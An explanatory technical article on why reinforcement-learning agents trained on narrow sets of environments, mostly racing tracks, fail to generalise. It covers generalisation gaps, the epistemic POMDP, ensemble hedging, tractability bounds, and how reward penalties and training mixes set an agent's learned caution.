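# Generalisation failure in reinforcement-learning agents trained on narrow distributions of tasks

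## How an agent is trained and tested on a set of environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in a setting, usually a simulated one, and receives a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects a higher score over time. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and at motor-racing games. However, an agent can be nearly perfect in the setting where it practised and then fail immediately in one that looks almost the same to a person. This is a failure of generalisation, and the usual suspected cause is practice on too narrow a range of settings.

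*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that many of the field's standard benchmarks score an agent on the same environment it trained in, so they cannot reveal a failure to generalise. The problem is hard to avoid outside benchmarks. Trial and error with a real car or drone is slow and causes damage, so developers usually train an agent in simulation and then deploy it in places it was not trained on. Racing is convenient for studying how agents perform in new places, because lap times measure speed and crashes measure risk.

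### One agent on one track

*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained to drive in a PlayStation racing simulator. Ten times a second during training, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers: the car's velocity and acceleration, its angle to the centre line of the track, 13 distance readings to the edges around it, the last steering command, whether the car is touching a wall, and how sharply the road bends over the next two seconds or so. The agent then chooses an action, which consists of a steering angle and one number that runs from full braking to full throttle. The policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network here, and training changes the network's numerical weights. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point, in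 this case 100 seconds of driving.

After every action comes a reward. What a racing team cares about is lap time, but a lap time arrives once per lap and gives little hint about which of several hundred commands was at fault. Fuchs and colleagues therefore rewarded progress along the centre line. A bare version of such a reward, with a penalty for crashing, is

$$r_t = (x_t - x_{t-1}) - k \cdot \mathrm{crash}_t$$

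where $x_t$ is the distance covered by step $t$, $\mathrm{crash}_t$ is 1 if the car crashes at that step and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the size of the penalty. Training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode and counts later ones for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Fuchs and colleagues used about 0.98, so at ten steps a second, a metre of progress made five seconds from now counts for roughly 36 per cent as much as a metre made now.

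These systems commonly train a value function alongside the policy, using a second network to estimate the return still to come from a given situation. When a car reaches a hairpin at full throttle, it has not yet lost any reward, but the value of its situation is already low. The training algorithm uses these estimates to evaluate actions well before the episode ends.

A reward of this form also determines how much risk is worth taking for speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is approaching a corner. Braking early is safe and yields 20 points of progress over the rest of the episode. Braking late yields 22 points but crashes the car with probability $p$, and a crash incurs a penalty of 4 and ends the episode with no further progress. Late braking then has an expected return of $22(1-p) - 4p = 22 - 26p$, which exceeds 20 when $p$ is below about 7.7 per cent. With a penalty of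 30, the threshold falls to about 3.8 per cent.

So a policy that maximises expected return will accept some crashes. The designer chooses the penalty, but $p$ depends on the corners, cars and opponents that the agent meets in training. An agent trained only on corners where late braking rarely causes a crash will learn to brake late. A trained policy's learned caution is the speed or progress it gives up to lower its chance of a crash.

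The penalty is hard to set. With no penalty, Fuchs and colleagues' agent did not brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls. Discounting encourages this, because braking reduces progress immediately, while the crash it prevents is a few seconds away. With a fixed penalty, the agent either carried on as before or, if the penalty was strong, braked to a standstill and stayed there. They settled on a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed.

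Other racing rewards have more terms but make the same trade-off. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) race drones through gates using a reward that weights progress at 1.0 and a crash at −4.0, and adds terms for passing through gates and for smooth control. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists eight components in the reward of GT Sophy, a later Gran Turismo agent from Sony AI, including progress, leaving the course, hitting walls, hitting other cars and gaining places.

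### From one track to a set of tracks

An environment, also called a task or a level, is one concrete setting in which an agent acts, such as one track with one car and one set of opponents. Studying generalisation requires several environments and a way to describe how they differ, usually a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The contextual version adds a context $c$, which distinguishes one environment from another.

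*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a definition in which the context is drawn at random at the start of an episode and must stay fixed until the episode ends. For a racing agent, $c$ might hold the track layout, the tyre grip, the mass of the car and the driving style of the opponents, with new values drawn for each episode. Tyre wear that reduces grip during an episode can still be modelled, but as part of the state rather than the context.

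A context can change the physics, what the sensors show, what earns reward and anything else about the problem except the set of available actions. The agent may or may not observe the context. A driving agent, for example, can typically see the road layout ahead but not how much grip the tyres have. A hidden context is itself a cause of failure. Kirk and colleagues leave problems with several agents out of their survey, but they note that one can treat other drivers mathematically as part of the environment's dynamics, which is what including opponents in the context does.

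The training distribution is the distribution of $c$ during training. It determines which environments the agent meets and how often. A policy trained on only one environment is a specialist, and a policy trained on many is a generalist. Developers can widen the distribution by drawing features such as mass, grip or layout at random, a technique called domain randomisation.

Now take one set of contexts for training, $C_{\text{train}}$, and another for testing, $C_{\text{test}}$. Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ when the simulator draws contexts from $C$. The generalisation gap is

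$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

A policy that averages 950 points on its training tracks and 600 on unseen ones has a generalisation gap of 350 points. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the test tracks.

An agent can have a small gap without generalising well. A car that never leaves the start line scores 0 on every track, so it has a perfect gap of 0 even though its policy is useless. The gap can also shrink or turn negative if the test tracks happen to be easier than the training tracks. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, not to replace it.

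Green and colleagues observe that in racing, the scale of the reward also differs from track to track, so a difference in average return may partly reflect which tracks went into each set. One could correct for this with regret, the return of the best possible policy in an environment minus the return that the agent earns there. But Green and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute the best possible policy for a large number of racetracks. They instead score the agent on each test track as one divided by its fastest lap time, or zero if the drone crashes or fails to complete a lap, and average the scores over the tracks.

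### Where to test, and what a score can show

A developer can test a trained policy on the training environments, on new environments from the same generator, or on environments outside the generator's range. A good result on one of these sets does not guarantee a good result on the others.

The common compromise is to test the agent on new environments from the same generator. In Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games from OpenAI, a program builds each level from a seed number. The standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full range of levels that the program can build. A good score on that test cannot come from memorising the 200 levels alone. However, it does not measure how the agent would perform on a kind of level that the program would never, or hardly ever, produce, which researchers call out of distribution.

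The edge of a generator's range is not always obvious. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is clearly outside the training range. A test with both at 0.5 is also outside it in a sense, because the agent has trained with each value but never with both together. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) uses a test of this sort in drone racing, with pairs of track and gate size that were held out of training. Its controllers are diffusion models and were not trained by reinforcement learning.

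Test sets can also mix the categories. Of the 40 unseen tracks that Green and colleagues use, 31 come from the same generator as the training tracks and nine are human designs. The nine are probably not far outside the generator's range, since Green and colleagues tuned it to produce tracks like those designed by humans. They list performance on new families of tracks as an open question.

A high score on the training environments shows little because very different policies can reach it. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) demonstrates this with two agents that walk through a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at the end of one arm. Agent A trained only on mazes where a sand floor went with a pill on the left and a grass floor with a pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations. On A's training mazes, the two agents were practically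 indistinguishable, and each went left for a left-hand pill with an estimated probability of 0.996. When the experimenters then placed the pill without regard to the floor, B's probability of going left for a left-hand pill stayed at 0.996, while A's dropped to 0.536, close to chance, because A had learned to go by the floor.

More testing on A's two original mazes would not have exposed this, because floor and pill always match there. Likewise, on a single racetrack, an agent that brakes at the bridge gets the same return as one that brakes when the road ahead tightens. Fuchs and colleagues trained an agent that lapped its track in 1:15.913, faster than the best of 52,303 human players (1:16.062). On a second track, with the same car, the same network got stuck in a hairpin and could not finish.

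Even on the right environments, average return can also mislead by hiding rare crashes. For example, one policy might score 1,000 points in every episode, while a faster one scores 1,002 but crashes at the start of one episode in a thousand, scoring −4. The faster policy has the higher average, at about 1,001, and a test of 100 episodes has roughly a 90 per cent chance of containing no crash. Most drone owners would presumably still prefer the slower policy, because a single crash at racing speed often destroys the machine.

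Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give a rule of thumb in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that one needs at least $1/\epsilon$ test episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. They tested agents in a driving simulator with randomly generated tracks. Random testing took about 1,000 episodes to find one collision with a wall for the median of five agents, and about 2,700 for the most reliable agent. A search over tracks from the same generator, guided by the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, needed about five episodes in the median case.

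### Four ways for training to be narrow

A training distribution is narrow when it contains few environments, or when its environments vary little in features that matter when the agent is deployed. Dividing narrowness into more specific kinds is useful because fixing one kind may not fix the others.

The simplest kind of narrow training distribution is a small number of environments. Fuchs and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three combinations of car and track, so each agent was trained on only one combination.

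Adding environments does not help much if they are all alike. An agent could train on ten thousand flat, dry, anticlockwise ovals and still have no practice at right-hand corners. *Factored Diffusion Policies* names five features of a drone race that can vary independently (track geometry, gate size, speed, venue and gate colour), and a huge training set may vary only one of them. A few environments may help a lot if they differ enough. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) describes a single drone-racing policy trained on only four tracks of very different shape. On tracks it had not trained on, it consistently outperformed a conventional planner that first predicts the opponent's movements and then plans around them, and it did slightly worse than policies trained for the specific track. This suggests that variety helps, though comparing four different tracks with four similar ones would test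 that more directly.

A training distribution can also include situations that the agent almost never meets. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) call this the exposure problem in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, which describes their racing agent, GT Sophy. To make a slingshot pass, a car has to sit in an opponent's slipstream on a long straight, which may happen a few times in a race or not at all. An agent can therefore drive many laps of the right track in the right car and barely practise the move. With help from a retired competitive player, the team identified such situations and started training episodes directly in varied versions of them.

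Finally, the opponents may all be of one kind. Under self-play, copies of the learning agent control the other cars, which takes little extra effort and has worked well in other games. Wurman and colleagues found it inadequate for racing. A human driver entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only its own copies runs into the back of the car and incurs the penalty. An agent can also learn to rely on an opponent's habits. If the car ahead always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. The team therefore trained the agent against a mix of opponents that included agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers.

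## Why the best policy in training can be wrong elsewhere

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the best policy for a reinforcement-learning agent's training environments can fail in new ones, even when both come from the same distribution. This differs from supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers and, given enough of them, can be expected to do roughly as well on new examples from the same source.

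"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult: Epistemic POMDPs and Implicit Partial Observability" gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in whichever zoo it visits. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which finds the otters 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The best policy in the training zoos is always to use the map, because the robot can learn to read every training map without error. In a new zoo, though, it might misread the map one time in five (an invented figure), and looking through the windows would then be the better policy. The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot hasn't seen enough training maps to learn how to read a new one reliably.

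### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues also turned image labelling into a small reinforcement-learning problem. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names one of ten categories. A right answer ends the episode with a reward of 0, while a wrong answer gives a reward of −1 and the agent guesses again at the same picture.

Suppose that, given everything in the training data, an unfamiliar picture shows a shirt with probability 0.5, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.2. An agent that always gives the same answer to the same picture will answer "shirt" every time. It finishes at once in half the cases and never finishes in the other half. An agent that crosses out wrong answers needs one guess with probability 0.5, two with probability 0.3 and three with probability 0.2, so its average is

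$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7 \text{ guesses.}$$

Crossing out answers requires a memory of earlier guesses. A policy without memory can still avoid getting stuck if it chooses at random. If it picks label $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ on every turn, it needs $1/\pi_i$ guesses on average when $i$ is the right label, and $\sum_i p_i/\pi_i$ guesses overall, where $p_i$ is the probability that $i$ is right. Ghosh and colleagues show that this overall average is lowest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. In this example, the probabilities $\pi_i$ are then about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

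| Rule for the unfamiliar picture | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | Never finishes in half the cases |
| Draw a label afresh on each turn, by the square-root rule | 2.9 |
| Start with the most likely label, then draw uniformly from all three | 2.5 |
| Work down from the most likely label, dropping wrong ones | 1.7 |

Training does not favour any of these rules over the others. Once the agent has learned the labels of the training pictures, it finishes on the first guess whichever of the four rules it follows.

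Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state. Each episode allowed up to 20 guesses. On new pictures, the agent either answered correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination, performed equally well in training and better on the new pictures.

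Other standard algorithms would run into the same problem. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that ignores the past and never acts at random, so an algorithm that treats the training pictures as the whole problem gains nothing by searching for any other kind. Supervised learning avoids the problem because it allows only one guess per picture, and the best single guess is the most likely label.

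### The epistemic POMDP

A finite set of training environments is compatible with many accounts of how unseen environments work. Each account is a complete Markov decision process, $\mathcal{M}$. Given a prior distribution over these accounts and the training data $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule gives a posterior, $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$, which is the probability of each account after training.

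From the agent's side, a test episode is then equivalent to the following game. At the start, someone draws one $\mathcal{M}$ from the posterior, keeps it fixed until the episode ends, and does not reveal which one it is. The agent sees the ordinary state $s$, but the full state of the game is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$. A problem with a hidden part of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part reflects a lack of knowledge. They prove that the expected test return of a policy $\pi$ equals its return in this game:

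$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

The equality requires that the true process really does come from the assumed prior.

The best policy in training can be wrong elsewhere even if the agent observes the context in full. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) repeats the standard observation that adding a fully observed context to the state restores an ordinary Markov decision process. This is true of the environment, but it doesn't give the agent data from new contexts. An agent that has trained on 20 tracks and sees the layout of a twenty-first still has no data on how its car will behave there at speed.

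In the epistemic POMDP, the best policy may do things that training never rewarded. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and three actions. Action A earns 1 point per step in one environment and loses 2 in the other, action B does the reverse, and waiting earns 0 in both. Waiting is not the best action in either environment, but A and B each lose half a point per step on average, so a policy without memory should hedge by waiting. An agent with memory would do better to try A once. It loses half a point on average on that step, but the reward reveals the environment, so the agent can then earn 1 point on every later step.

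A policy can be optimal in nearly every environment that fits the data and still be a bad choice. If switching earns 1 point per step in 99 per cent of these environments but loses 199 points per step in the rest, always switching loses 1 point per step on average. Tossing a coin between switching and staying put loses half a point, and always staying put loses nothing.

Randomness helped in the guessing game, but adding it everywhere, as many training algorithms do to encourage exploration, can make a policy much worse. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a tree of left-right choices where the goal is at either the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a direction at random at the top, then keeps going the same way, and reaches the goal on half its attempts. With ten levels, a policy that also takes a wrong turn one time in ten at each lower level succeeds on about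 19 per cent of attempts. If it chooses left or right with equal probability at every level, it succeeds on about 0.1 per cent.

Later theoretical work has calculated how much an agent can gain by adapting during the test. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), which applies the idea to reasoning by language models, considers a search tree with four equally likely answers. A policy that looks only at the current state earns an expected return of 1/4, while one that remembers its failed attempts earns 1. In a tree of depth $d$, the first policy earns only $1/2^{d-1}$, so the advantage of adapting can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This example favours adaptation as much as possible because wrong answers carry no penalty.

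The best adaptive policy is usually impractical to compute. It has to plan over combinations of a state and a belief about which environment the agent is in. *EUBRL* (2025) explains that there are typically too many combinations to list and that the belief must be recalculated at every new state. Exploring during a test also reduces reward, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes. The same paper distinguishes the epistemic POMDP from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to adapt to a family of tasks that actually differ. In the epistemic POMDP there is one true process, possibly with many contexts, and the uncertainty comes only from missing data, so more training environments should reduce it.

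Much of the recent work in this line concerns offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats this problem as an epistemic POMDP. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a broader objective that draws a new model of the environment from the posterior at each step, and shows that it reduces to the usual Bayesian objective if the model stays fixed for the episode. Whether the model is redrawn or fixed affects how the agent behaves. For example, a driving agent could not learn about the next corner by testing its brakes if the road's grip changed at random on every step.

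### An ensemble that hedges

Ghosh and colleagues derived a training method, LEEP, from the epistemic POMDP. It trains an ensemble of four policies to represent different explanations that fit the data. Each policy gets a random sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement, so the samples overlap but differ. Each trains with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and is penalised when its action probabilities differ from those of a combined policy. LEEP forms the combined policy by taking the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescaling the results to sum to one.

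As an invented example, suppose three members turn left with probability 0.9 and the fourth turns right with probability 0.9. A plain average gives left a probability of 0.7. LEEP instead compares the highest probability any member gives each direction. Both are 0.9, so it turns each way half the time. If all four members turn left with probability 0.9, the combined policy does too. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the combined policy's return, averaged over the sampled accounts, is at least the members' average return minus a term that grows with their disagreement. The penalty comes from this inequality.

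LEEP and PPO were trained on 200 levels from each of four Procgen games in which earlier work had found a large generalisation gap, with five runs per game. LEEP had a higher test return than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not. LEEP's four policies together used the same number of simulator steps as the single PPO policy, so extra experience cannot explain the gain. Using an ensemble explains part of it, since four policies without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less.

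These results support only part of the theory. LEEP's policy has no memory, so it cannot rule out actions that have already failed. It can only hedge by acting more randomly where the ensemble's members disagree. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four members are a crude approximation of the full range of environments that fit the training data.

### When generalisation is tractable

The epistemic POMDP describes the best policy given the training data, but not how much experience an algorithm needs to find a policy that works across many environments. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) study this question for environments that share their states, actions and starting point. They measure experience in queries, each one simulated action, and call learning tractable if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the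 number of steps $H$, the number of actions $|\mathcal{A}|$ and the number of features $d$ that describe a state and action.

When environments are very similar, a developer could train on one and use the policy in all of them. If rewards are scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, the return of any policy differs between environments by at most $H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\xi_r$ and $\xi_{tr}$ are the largest differences per step in rewards and transition probabilities. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the length that Fuchs and colleagues used in Gran Turismo, a reward difference of 0.0001 per step changes the return by at most 0.1. The bound no longer guarantees anything once the differences are around $1/H$ per step.

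At that point, learning can become intractable even under generous assumptions. Malik and colleagues assume that one policy earns the best possible return from the starting point in every environment, that each environment is easy to solve on its own, and that the algorithm can query any state. They construct a family of environments in which any algorithm needs on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ or $2^d$ queries, whichever is smaller, to come within 0.25 of the best simple policy. With two actions ($|\mathcal{A}| = 2$), 50 steps ($H = 50$) and at least 50 features ($d \geq 50$), that is about $10^{15}$ queries. The small differences in reward are enough to hide the shared policy among all possible action sequences.

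Learning becomes tractable if the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state and all the environments have the same deterministic dynamics. The algorithm builds a plan one step at a time. At each step it samples many environments, tries every action in each, estimates the best return available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. This works because one policy can achieve those best returns in all the environments. If the shared policy is nearly optimal only from the starting point, the best continuation after an action may differ between environments, and the average then overstates what any single policy can achieve.

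Even in the tractable case, the formula requires about two million sampled environments at each step for two actions, 50 steps, a target error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure. Malik and colleagues describe their positive result as several steps removed from practice, and it is even further removed from racing. Different tracks do not share their states, opponents make the dynamics unpredictable, and if the agent cannot observe grip, no single braking point is nearly optimal on both wet and dry asphalt. The negative result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that racing itself is hard.

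*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the related result that, for some families of environments, no algorithm can find the best policy for each individual environment. The same is true when an agent learns from recorded data without further interaction. The paper therefore aims for a small zero-shot gap over the whole family.

### Extrapolating from one training context

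Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, add a different kind of assumption, namely that small changes in the context change the environment smoothly and that the agent has access to the rates of change. Their method modifies the Bellman equation, which defines the value $Q$ of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

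$$Q(s, a, c) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^c + \gamma\, Q(s', a', c)\right]$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. An agent that trains only in context $c_0$ does not have the rewards and next states for another context $c$. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces them with straight-line approximations around $c_0$. If the dynamics are deterministic and $f^c(s,a)$ is the next state, the approximation is

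$$f^c(s,a) \approx f^{c_0}(s,a) + \partial_c f^{c_0}(s,a)\,(c - c_0)$$

The algorithm takes each recorded step from the training context, approximates what would have happened in a nearby context, and trains on the altered step.

A 1,000 kg car with a braking force of 10,000 newtons loses 1 metre per second in a tenth of a second. For an 1,100 kg car, the straight-line estimate of the loss is 0.900 metres per second and the true figure is 0.909. For a 1,200 kg car, the estimate is 0.800 and the true figure is 0.833, so doubling the distance from the training context $c_0$ makes the error nearly four times as large. Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in action values similarly grows at most with the square of the distance from $c_0$, within the range of their theorems. They also prove that a policy that is nearly optimal under the approximation is nearly optimal in the true environments,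 as long as the error in the values is small.

The range has no universal size. For random dynamics, one condition is that the distance from $c_0$ stays below $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ bounds how sharply the transition probabilities curve as the context changes. An $M$ of 4 allows a distance of up to 0.5 in whatever units measure the context, and an $M$ of 100 allows only 0.1. For deterministic dynamics the limit comes through the discount factor:

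$$\gamma\,(D + M\lVert c - c_0\rVert)(1 + L) < 1$$

where $M$ now bounds the curvature of the next-state function, $D$ bounds how strongly the next state responds to small changes in its inputs, and $L$ bounds how strongly the policy's actions respond to what it observes. This is restrictive for driving. A car's next position is its current position plus a small movement, which already makes $D$ at least 1. With Fuchs and colleagues' discount factor of about 0.98, the rest of the product has to stay below about 1.02, and that leaves little room for a policy whose steering responds strongly to the road.

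The method can still work where the guarantee does not apply. Chapman and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomisation, which has the advantage of also training the agent in nearby contexts. On a pendulum task, the new method and randomisation both consistently beat ordinary training, and the new method did much better than randomisation in some contexts. On a simulated running task, the new method performed about as well as randomisation at most target speeds, but ordinary training did best at the highest speeds.

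In all these tests, the agent receives the context as an input, but a racing agent often cannot observe grip. The smoothness assumption also fails when a car can hit a wall, because a slightly heavier car may hit a barrier that a lighter one just misses.

### Test states within reach of training

What an agent can learn from its training environments also depends on which parts of them it visits. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions in the training environments leads to it with non-zero probability. On a racetrack, a car facing backwards in the gravel is in a reachable state, even though the best policy never goes there. A track not used in training is unreachable, because steering cannot change the track. An unreachable test environment can still come from the same distribution as the training environments.

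A policy that is optimal in every state reachable from the training starting states is also optimal in any test that starts from one of those reachable states, since no action leads out of the reachable set. Weltevrede and colleagues drew this conclusion in their 2023 work on replay and tested it in a small grid of four rooms. They trained agents from 40 starting states and varied how long the agents explored with random actions, from the first 50,000 steps of training to all 500,000. Training scores were about the same, but the agents that explored for longer chose the best action in more of the reachable states and did better from new starting positions. They also did better when the doorways were in new places, a case the proof doesn't cover because those test states can't be reached from the training ones.

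*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for that last result. It uses a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts in a different arm and the background is a different colour, so along the best routes the colour alone predicts which way to go. An agent trained with PPO did almost perfectly on these tasks but was unreliable when the background had a new colour. The paper's method, also called Explore-Go, begins each episode with up to eight random steps and trains the agent only on what comes afterwards. The agent then sees each colour in every arm, where different actions are right, so the colour stops being a useful cue. Over 100 runs, agents trained this way did significantly better on new colours.

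Exploration helps here because the agent can walk to another arm while the background stays the same. It could not have helped in Déletang and colleagues' T-shaped maze, where no action could separate the colour of the floor from the position of the pill. On a racetrack, a car that sometimes reaches a bridge slowly can learn that the bridge alone is no reason to brake, but it still gets no practice at kinds of corner that the track doesn't have.

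For unreachable states, the benefit depends on what the agent finds while exploring, and the results are less consistent. In Procgen, where Weltevrede and colleagues count all test levels as unreachable, Explore-Go appeared to help in three games and to do slightly worse than PPO in two, with no significant difference in the other 11. They suspect that their exploring agent did not find enough new kinds of state. It also took simulator steps that PPO could use for training.

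### Predictions to check, and where racing differs

The theory of Ghosh and colleagues makes predictions that a racing simulator could test. Among agents with equal training scores, those with memory should do better at an unfamiliar level of grip if they can infer it from how the car responds. Acting randomly should help where an ensemble's members disagree and hurt where they agree. Both the disagreement and the benefit from hedging should shrink as the number of training environments grows.

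The posterior is harder to test because nobody can write it down for a neural network that learns from images. Test return also equals return in the epistemic POMDP only if the prior is right. If an agent scores poorly on a new family of tracks, the cause could be a policy that handles uncertainty badly or a prior that gave such tracks almost no weight.

Races also violate the assumption that the environment stays fixed for an episode, because a human opponent may work out the agent's habits during the race. The assumption holds only if the model's state includes the opponents' learning.

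The biggest difference from the guessing game is that a wrong guess can end the race. If the first mistake also ended the guessing game, crossing out wrong answers would not help, and the best policy would name the most likely label and succeed half the time. An agent that crashes because it braked too late at the first corner may learn that the track is slippery, but it can't use that information later in the race. Memory can still help if the agent can test the grip safely, for example by braking lightly on the straight. Otherwise, it has to choose a speed that works acceptably across all the levels of grip it might face.

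## A calculation of how the training mix sets speed and caution

If an agent cannot test the grip safely, the speed it learns depends on how often the corners were slippery in training. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A car arrives at a corner, and the agent cannot see whether the corner is dry or slippery. Going fast earns $f = 1$ on a dry corner and costs $c = 10$ on a slippery one. Going slowly earns $s = 0.6$ on both. If a share $p$ of corners is slippery, going fast earns on average

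$$(1-p)f - pc = f - p(f+c)$$

which is more than $s$ when

$$p < \frac{f-s}{f+c} = \frac{0.4}{11} \approx 3.6\%$$

An agent therefore learns to go fast when 1 per cent of the corners in training are slippery, and to go slowly when 10 per cent are.

| Slippery corners in training | Learned choice | Average reward with 1% slippery | Average reward with 10% slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fast | 0.89 | −0.1 |
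| 10% | Slow | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each agent makes the best choice for its own training corners, so more training on the same mix would not help. If each agent drives the other's corners, the first drives too fast and loses 0.7 per corner compared with driving slowly. The second drives too slowly and loses 0.29 per corner compared with driving fast.

In the epistemic POMDP, $p$ would be the probability that the agent assigns to a new corner being slippery, given its training data. The same formula applies to traffic if the hidden feature is whether another driver will give way.

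### Changing the penalty or the mix

Doubling the crash penalty to 20 lowers the threshold from 3.6 to 1.9 per cent. A developer can thus make the agent more cautious by raising the penalty or by adding slippery corners. To compare the two, rewrite the condition for going fast in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{f-s}{s+c}$$

The sum $s + c$ is what the agent loses by going fast instead of slowly on a slippery corner. Multiplying the odds of a slippery corner by some number has the same effect on the choice as multiplying $s + c$ by that number. Raising the share of slippery corners from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies the odds by 11, which has the same effect as keeping the share at 1 per cent and raising the penalty from 10 to 116. A developer who adjusts the penalty until the agent drives sensibly in training has therefore adjusted it for that mix only.

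*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies a similar calculation to nine published reward functions. It compares staying parked, completing a trip and crashing halfway, and finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns. Seven of the functions give crashing halfway a higher return than staying parked, so they would favour driving at any crash risk. The strictest would still favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes as the paper estimates for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

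Fuchs and colleagues found that too high a penalty can also stop an agent from driving at all. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and increasing it as the agent improves.

### When a curriculum changes the mix

A developer who uses a curriculum can also change the share of slippery corners by accident. A curriculum changes the training environments as the agent learns, often by choosing those where the agent has the most to gain. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, warn that a curriculum could give a driving agent so much practice on hidden ice that it drives slowly even in good weather.

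Jiang and colleagues first tested the problem in a game where an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is the right choice in 70 per cent of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is right in the other 30 per cent and gives 10. Always choosing the banana therefore averages 3.0, against 2.1 for the apple. The apple becomes the better choice only when it is right in more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77 per cent. A curriculum that controlled both the rooms and the right fruit kept changing which fruit had the higher average reward, and the agent trained on it did worst. When they held the apple's share at 70 per cent and let the curriculum control only the rooms, the agent learned to choose the banana and solved more complex layouts.

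They then used a racing simulator in which any section of track could have invisible black ice, where the car could neither accelerate nor brake. In the mix they treated as realistic, about 6 per cent of sections were icy on average. They tested the agents on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. With the realistic amount of ice, an agent trained with a standard curriculum had an average return of 543 over 10 runs, against 618 for one whose curriculum kept ice at its realistic frequency. The standard curriculum had given its agent too little ice. Jiang and colleagues suggest this was because ice-free tracks offered larger returns and therefore larger regret, and the curriculum favours tracks with high regret. They report returns rather than speeds, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the agent drove too fast.

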